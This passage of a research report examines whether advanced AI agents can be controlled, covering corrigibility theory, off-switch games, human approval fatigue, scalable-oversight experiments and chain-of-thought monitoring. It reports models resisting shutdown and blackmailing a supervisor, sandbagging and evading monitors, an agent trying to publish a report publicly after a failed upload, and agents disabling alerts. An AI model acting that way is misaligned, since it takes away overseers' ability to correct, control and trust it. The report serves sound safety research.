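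The proof is valid, but it applies equally to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, since systems that learn are harder to predict. This doubt is reasonable, but it comes from how such systems work, not from the theorem. The halting problem is also undecidable only for machines with unlimited memory. For a real computer, the question can be answered in principle, though finding the answer could take far longer than anyone can wait.

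### Yampolskiy on uncontrollability and unmonitorability

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they try to solve it, but he found no rigorous argument that the control problem is. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to that would also cover the easier cases. In his view, partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

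Yampolskiy also argues that people can't have both control and safety. If they keep control, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI has control, they no longer do. He illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because it has calculated that exercise would do the passenger good.

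The dilemma rules out perfect control, but controllability requires only that people can reach an acceptable state in time. A car that pulls over safely on request and never chooses the destination would meet that standard on most journeys. The worst-case argument also doesn't show that simpler systems are uncontrollable. A solution for a self-improving superintelligence would work for them too, but they could be controllable even if no such solution exists. Yampolskiy says that engineers can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between, which include today's agents, to future work. His point about the burden of proof is stronger because it applies to today's agents as well.

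In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), Yampolskiy argues that some capabilities of advanced AI systems are impossible to monitor. He defines monitorability as the ability to observe, understand and predict a system's behaviour, so that people can identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects and intervene before they occur. He argues that this is impossible for some capabilities because parts that engineers understand individually can interact in unexpected ways, and because people react much more slowly than software. He thinks AI systems used as monitors would face the same limit, but he accepts that people can predict general trends and perhaps some specific capabilities.

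These arguments are informal, and their standard for controllability is whether problems can be foreseen. Advocates of iterative deployment already accept that tests before release can't reveal everything, and rely instead on noticing problems while the harm is still reversible.

### Verifying a restricted design

The halting-problem proof rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". If an operator runs only programs that such a checker has proved safe, no program that is harmful by the chosen definition will run, though some harmless ones will be rejected too. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they call a system containable only if the control also lets it act whenever it would do no harm. A safety regulator doesn't need that extra condition. But a checker that rejected everything would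 be safe and useless, so the practical question is how many useful systems could pass.

Restricting the question can also make it answerable. No general method can determine whether any given program ever stops, but running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within that limit. Alfonseca and colleagues used the example of "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, and noted that nobody had managed to analyze about 40 tiny programs with five internal states. The general problem remains undecidable, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it for five-state programs by working through the cases and producing a computer-checked proof.

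Engineers use formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, in fields such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that the restrictions it requires would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which people would want for open-ended problems such as epidemics and poverty. This is a good objection to verifying a whole general-purpose agent, but developers can also verify a small program that the agent's actions must pass through. The wholesaler's bank, for example, could prove that its software never releases more than €1,000 a day on the agent's instructions, without knowing how the agent works. The proof would not cover anything else the agent does.

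Safeguarded AI, a research programme led by David Dalrymple at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims to extend this approach to much more capable systems. Its main components are a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI will act, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks proofs. A powerful AI, which nobody has to trust, would help write the model and propose a solution with a proof that it meets the specification. The verifier would be a much simpler program, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, and a "gatekeeper" would let only verified solutions operate.

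This proposal answers the undecidability argument because the gatekeeper can refuse anything that comes without a valid proof. The difficulty is then getting the world model and the specification right. If the model of the wholesaler's business assumes that every invoice is genuine, a proof that the agent pays only against invoices gives no protection against forged ones. Accurate models are easiest to imagine for bounded tasks like balancing a power grid, where engineers know the relevant physics. An agent that reads email and negotiates with strangers would need a model of human behaviour that nobody knows how to write. The proposal is therefore a good reply to the claim that safety proofs are impossible in principle, but it is not yet evidence that developers could obtain one for a general-purpose agent.

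Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a similar undecidability result for agents that an attacker may have altered. He sees three options for dealing with it: restrict the class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to accept the first, and argues instead that a verifier can efficiently check safety over a limited number of steps, though the guarantee covers only those steps. He considers runs of thousands of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes, which is short for an agent that works for days. His method also relies on statistical queries, and a finite sample can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

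### Corrigibility

Even a verified switch is of limited use if the agent has a reason to keep people from pressing it. A corrigible system accepts correction, retraining or shutdown without resisting. Nate Soares and three colleagues set out the problem of designing such a system in 2015. In Nayebi's summary of their criteria, the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the button, doesn't try to get the button pressed, and builds only successors that also respect shutdown. Otherwise it pursues its task normally. Their broader description, quoted by Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that the agent should not deceive its programmers and should tend to repair broken safety measures.

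These criteria are hard to combine. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if people press its shutdown button first, and there is a 30% chance they will. Its expected score is 7 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables it. The incentive to disable the button comes from the task, not from a survival instinct. The designer might try to remove this incentive by also awarding 10 points for being shut down. The agent would then have no reason to disable the button or to protect it, so a slight saving in effort could determine whether it disables the button. With 11 points for shutdown, it would do best by pressing the button itself. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) summarise the 2015 result in *The Off-Switch Game*, designers could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

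### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore changed the agent's goal. In their game, the agent tries to maximise value for a human but doesn't know exactly what the human values. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the proposed action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the human never makes a mistake, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent does better by leaving the off switch working because the human's decision contains information the agent lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fully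 rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either way.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e*

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. The same calculation with other probabilities shows that the limit becomes stricter as the agent becomes more confident.

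| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the agent waits only if it expects the human to be wrong less often than it would be. That is reassuring when the agent is unsure, but worrying when it is confidently wrong, because it then sees little reason to wait. Delay lowers the highest human error rate the agent will accept. If waiting subtracts 3 points in the first case, that limit falls from 40% to 10%.

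Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favourable model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They still find that an agent may stop deferring when it is certain enough and the human is unreliable enough. They don't always regard this as a fault, and write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone. But an agent might wrongly judge a competent supervisor to be just as unreliable.

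In later versions of the game, much still depends on the agent's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite danger, that an agent with too much uncertainty asks so often that it is no longer useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and an agent facing an imperfectly rational human leaves its off switch enabled only if it remains uncertain. Nayebi reports a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues that when the human and the agent see different parts of the situation, giving the human more information can make the agent less inclined to wait.

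All these versions assume that the agent is trying to serve the human's interests. An agent that pursues its own task score would treat the human's decision as an obstacle, as in the example with the 30% chance of shutdown.

### Shutdownable agents since 2024

The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalised that example in a 2024 theorem. In Thorstad's reconstruction, an agent that has consistent preferences and plans ahead will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the results of staying on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers the results of being off. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about results and does not object to the act of tampering with the button.

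Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays €100 more, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music won't be swayed by €100. Similarly, the agent would have no reason to give up even a little of what it wants for a longer run.

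Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents on this principle in work published in 2026. Thorstad describes their experiments in gridworlds, simple grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The researchers scored neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices across the possible game lengths. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores the maximum of 1, and one that always extends the game scores 0. They scored usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

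Thorstad objects that the method imposes a heavy "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press it and collects both coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. If the short game were worth 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Much of this loss follows from the property that Cullen and colleagues wanted, because an agent that gave up nothing to avoid delaying its shutdown would be the ordinary agent. Thorstad's objection is strongest for tasks where the user would be happy for the agent to carry on, though the user could perhaps set a longer run from the start in those cases.

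Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop, either because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about their wishes. He makes a related criticism of a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. Under that assumption, an agent with most of these goals would keep running in unfamiliar situations, because there are many ways to continue and only one way to stop. Thorstad replies that models generalise from experience, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

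He criticizes arguments about existential catastrophe, and his criticism mostly doesn't apply to the everyday problem of systems resisting shutdown. He doesn't expect critics to dispute that some future systems will do this in some situations unless developers intervene. Experiments on whether current models accept shutdown give mixed results.

Nayebi offers the most ambitious positive result. He first proves that no single reward score can satisfy all five criteria in every situation where an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward or cause disasters that its score counts as good. He then divides the score into five parts, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He weights these far enough apart that, in a single decision, no success at the task can make up for disobedience,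 and proves that the best strategy in that case is always to wait for approval. But an obedient agent can still do harm under a careless supervisor, and Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent.

The extension to long runs is much weaker. His proof requires each safety margin to exceed everything the agent could gain or lose in all later steps. Because of how he orders the weights, this is possible only if the agent values each step at less than a ninth of the one before, which is very short-sighted for an agent meant to complete a week's work. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. If each step counts for a tenth of the one before, the bound for five steps is over 11,000 times the bound for one, given the same errors and margins.

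Developers would also have to train a model to estimate the five scores. Nayebi's guarantee assumes that the model's error stays small in every possible history, including those that never came up in training, and no set of tests could establish this.

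## Can people, or AI monitors working for them, follow what the system does?

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose agent will stay correctable, so its operators have to notice when it goes wrong, either by watching it themselves or by having other AI systems watch it. Most laws and company policies rely on human supervision, but psychologists described its weaknesses decades before AI agents existed.

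### Why supervision weakens as automation improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, that human operators matter more as systems become more advanced, but that automation also makes them worse at the job. Operators matter more because engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to them, including taking over when the machinery fails.

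Operators who only watch a process lose skill, because people learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds knows much less. The supervisor of an AI agent that has been working for hours has to catch up in the same way, which lengthens the decision delay.

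Human monitors also lose attention. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) applies this limit to drivers who must take over a self-driving car in an emergency. Agents that rarely fail are just as dull to watch, so making them more reliable can make the remaining failures harder to catch.

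People also tend to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recounts this study, adds that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

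Agents make this worse because they usually present a decision and ask people to agree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people agree with an AI system more readily if they see its decision before forming their own. It also criticises developers for measuring agents mainly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treating the quality of supervision as a separate matter.

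Engineers distinguish three roles for a human supervisor. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall performance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, all three were meant for a classifier that hands its output to a human. If an agent takes hundreds of actions in an afternoon, a person in the loop has to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, who over time stop paying close attention to what they approve.

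### A controlled test of human approval

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which Anthropic measured how well such approvals work. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

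The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But even early in a session, they approved roughly five in six, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer protecting a company's database. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making automated review the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. And a comparison on dangerous commands doesn't show how many harmless ones each method would block. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

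Ordinary use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so even careful users would approve most of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. They may examine plans more closely because there are fewer of them and each matters more, though they may also disagree with plans more often.

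Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose between the two methods themselves, and another AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

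### How users supervise agents in practice

If approving every action works badly, supervisors might do better to let the agent run and intervene when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the most detailed data on how often they do this. It draws on 998,481 randomly selected tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) from the public API, which customers use to build products on Claude. It also covers Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data directly, so Claude classified it, and the researchers checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

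| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions without manual approvals | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% among users with around 10 sessions, about 9% among experienced users |
| Typical (median) length of a turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
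| API actions with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on highly complex ones |
| API actions by agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| API actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic considers these stops a form of oversight, but says Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

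Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but they approve fewer individual actions and step in when something needs redirecting. It therefore argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It says regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively.

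The experiment with testers supports the case against compulsory approvals. There is less evidence that interruption works better. When Anthropic classified the reasons for interruptions, the most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These reasons show that users pay attention to whether the job gets done, but not that they would catch a dangerous action in time. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Researchers could test interruption properly by hiding dangerous actions in long sessions and counting how many a supervisor stops by interrupting.

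Anthropic also couldn't link separate API requests into sessions, so it had to analyse each action alone. Several harmless actions may add up to a harmful sequence, and a small share of irreversible actions can still affect many tasks. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found about four turns in a typical session and around ten actions per turn. If each of those 40 actions had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one irreversible action. This calculation only illustrates how a low rate per action can become a much higher rate per task, because it combines data from two different groups of users and real irreversible actions probably cluster.

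The true rates of human involvement are probably lower than the API figures, because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. But customers may also review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. Nearly half of all the tool calls came from software engineering, where people can check a program by running it. Checking an agent's legal or medical work may take far more expertise.

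In newer figures from Anthropic, covering sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Those who knew the subject best delegated most, with a request from an expert leading to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

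### When agents produce more than people can review

Supervisors who don't watch an agent at work can still check what it produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to such checks at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before accepting it.

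By April 2026, monthly pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled. AI tools by then contributed to about 90% of the changes. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combined with the growth in volume, this implies that changes without any human review became roughly nine times as common.

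Human reviews also became less thorough. Human reviewers commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and 21% later. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Over the same period, the typical change grew from 35 to 61 lines. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close reading and to have approved the additional changes without reading them closely.

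Yet He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-assisted change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, though this is only a rough sign of quality. Automated review may have been an adequate replacement for much of the human work. But these measures mainly capture faults that people notice quickly, and He and colleagues caution that they miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. Rare but serious failures could also become much more common without changing the average. The company was unusually favourable to AI, so other firms may not see the same results.

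*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that supervision can keep up with more capable agents only if each change takes less effort to supervise as the number of changes rises. Software would perform every check it can, and people would concentrate on decisions, which are much rarer than changes. This fits the evidence that users reject far more plans than permission requests.

Reviewing an agent's plan works less well when the plan is sound and the agent goes wrong while carrying it out. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated classifier blocked the attempt. Somebody who had approved the plan would have had no reason to expect this. If people review only decisions, another system has to monitor the agent's actions.

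### AI systems that oversee stronger AI systems

An AI monitor doesn't get tired and can read everything an agent does. But the agent may be more capable than its monitor, because developers want to supervise each new model with systems they already trust. Methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system are called scalable oversight.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly such supervision fails. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

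*chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400))*

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. Each model has one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared both scores with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They modelled skill at a game as flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rising with general ability, and flat again once the model plays perfectly.

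The table gives their estimates of the overseer's success when the system it must ultimately supervise is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | What greater general ability improves | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden opponent through discussion and votes | Detection more than deception | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two models that argue for opposite answers | Judging on most question sets, but hardly persuasion | 51.7% |
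| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Hiding faults more than finding them | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor prevents an AI from escaping a fictional laboratory | Monitoring, but hardly escape | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. Success falls further as the gap widens, approaching chance in Debate.

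These figures assume that the overseer uses an intermediate step wherever one helps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both their skills rise one point for each point of general ability. If the Guard supervises a system 400 points stronger in one step, it is 200 points ahead and has a 76% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, it is 400 points ahead each time and wins both with a probability of 0.91 × 0.91, or 83%. Four steps lower the figure to 80%. More layers of supervision help only when the task favours the supervisor. If the Guard has no initial advantage, one step gives a 9% chance of success and two give 6%.

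Developers would also have to repeat the process for later systems. Engels and colleagues note that if any failure caused a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control would fall exponentially with the number of rounds. Even with a 95% chance of success in each round, the chance of still having control after 14 rounds would be below half.

The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts for real agents, because Engels and colleagues instructed the models to misbehave, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. The debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge instead of opposing each other. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, and a working fault from a strong model was no harder to detect than one from a weaker model. The experiment does establish that the type of task matters a great deal,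 so a monitor's good results on one task can't be assumed to hold on another.

Monitors in current products perform much better because they face easier problems. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns that the miss rate on real traffic may differ. The test also provides little evidence of how the classifier would perform against a future agent that understands it better than its designers do.

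### Reading a model's reasoning

An agent is easier to monitor if the monitor can see why it acts. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. If an agent writes that it intends to ignore a restriction, a monitor may catch the plan before the agent carries it out. A log of actions is more reliable evidence of what the agent has done, but it shows only past actions. Monitors can use both by reading a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of actions and the reasoning behind them. This addresses the weakness of checks that judge each step separately.

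OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, says the company monitors full trajectories in internal use. It also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside users, which takes significant computing power. But the overview reports that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the written reasoning contains less of the information that would reveal misconduct.

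*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI tested whether monitors could follow what Astra does, both when the model behaved as usual and when it had incentives to evade the monitor. Under adversarial conditions, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that such evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

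Astra also has more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and took this as reassurance about monitoring. According to the news site Forkast, the score for such control rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in Astra. A model that can shape its written reasoning can more easily leave out whatever a monitor is looking for, though Forkast calls the higher score an improvement.

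OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also says that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but because monitorability is falling too, the drop in flags could mean that the model misbehaves less or that the monitor detects less of what it does. Only evidence from outside the monitored reasoning can show which explanation is right.

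In 2025 several OpenAI employees, including its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably no longer serve its present purpose. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which lets the model do more of its processing internally instead of in words. The experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worry less about Astra itself than that other companies may take this design further, until people can't read the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability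 remains a core goal, but that auditors also need methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

### When a monitor shares the system's faults

A second monitor helps only by catching what the first one misses. Data from Anthropic's experiment allow a rough check of how often people and software catch each other's misses, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands.

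| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers and the classifier had made mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, instead of six. The commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to look harmless to people too. Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

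Two AI monitors may be even more alike. The closest evidence comes from scientific peer review, where *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals with the help of 45 scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. Another AI reviewer therefore adds less that is new, although overlap in what reviewers find isn't the same as overlap in what they miss. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points they alone raised were correct.

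The same problem affects some of the evidence about supervision. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude rated the risk and autonomy of Claude's actions. If the model fails to recognize some kind of risk, it may take a risky action and also rate it as safe. In manual checks, Anthropic's researchers found one such consistent error, the overestimate of human involvement, but privacy rules limited how much they could check.

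Developers can reduce this dependence by using a monitor from a different family of models, or by giving it evidence that the agent doesn't produce, such as a bank's record of payments. The agent must not be able to tamper with that evidence, since agents have sometimes switched off alerts meant to report on them. Human experts could also provide a more independent check, as they do in peer review, but the reviewers at He and colleagues' company completed only about three reviews with comments a month.

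## Do AI models accept correction in experiments?

If monitors and reviewers can miss the same faults, it matters more that an agent stops when someone notices a fault and tells it to. In recent experiments, most models usually stopped when told to, but the results varied widely with the wording of the request and the setting. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the cases where models did not stop.

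### The evidence up to mid-2025

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Risto Uuk and colleagues rated how well 19 studies support fears of loss of control. They looked at eight properties that theorists associate with AI systems escaping human control. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

The ratings covered three kinds of validity. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of self-preservation has poor construct validity if the model kept running only because it misunderstood its instructions. Content validity is how fully a test covers the property being measured, so a test of open refusal alone would miss a model that hides its abilities. External validity is how well the result would hold outside the experiment, with other models and in real work.

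Three raters independently scored each kind of validity as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and the majority decided. If a study had even one insufficient score, its evidence was labelled "speculative". Otherwise, two or three reasonable scores made the evidence "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if it counted against the property. All other evidence was labelled "weakly" plausible or implausible. Each property received the label of its best evidence, unless other studies contradicted it. If the evidence on the two sides was about equally strong, the property was labelled speculative.

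| Property | Meaning | Assessments for / against | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting on its own | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong elsewhere | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
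| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the way training scores it | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in, and acting on that | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in pursuit of some aim | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control overall as "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. A very likely danger would still be only weakly plausible if the experiments on it were poor. The researchers also don't calculate an overall risk from the eight properties, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine.

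The best-known study of self-preservation shows why the grades are low. In Thorstad's account, Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It then threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The full study tested 16 models in similar crises. Uuk and colleagues object that models in these scenarios could preserve their goals only by causing harm, and that they sometimes cited the company's interests rather than their own survival.

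No study had high external validity, and only one scored well on the other two kinds of validity. That study found evidence against situational awareness and earned the top grade despite its doubtful external validity, so even a "highly plausible" label would not mean that anyone had seen the behaviour in real use. Replication is speculative because the two studies of it conflict. One reported success but did not show the whole process from start to finish, and the other found that models fell short on the component tasks.

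The grades depend heavily on the raters, who were unanimous on only 60% of the scores, though they rarely differed by more than one step. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative, while more lenient raters would have raised agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible" and reversed the verdict on situational awareness. The studies were chosen partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but the evidence still received only weak grades.

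The review also covers only models released up to mid-2025. Several newer experiments have tested the systems that followed.

### Whether agents stop when told to

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

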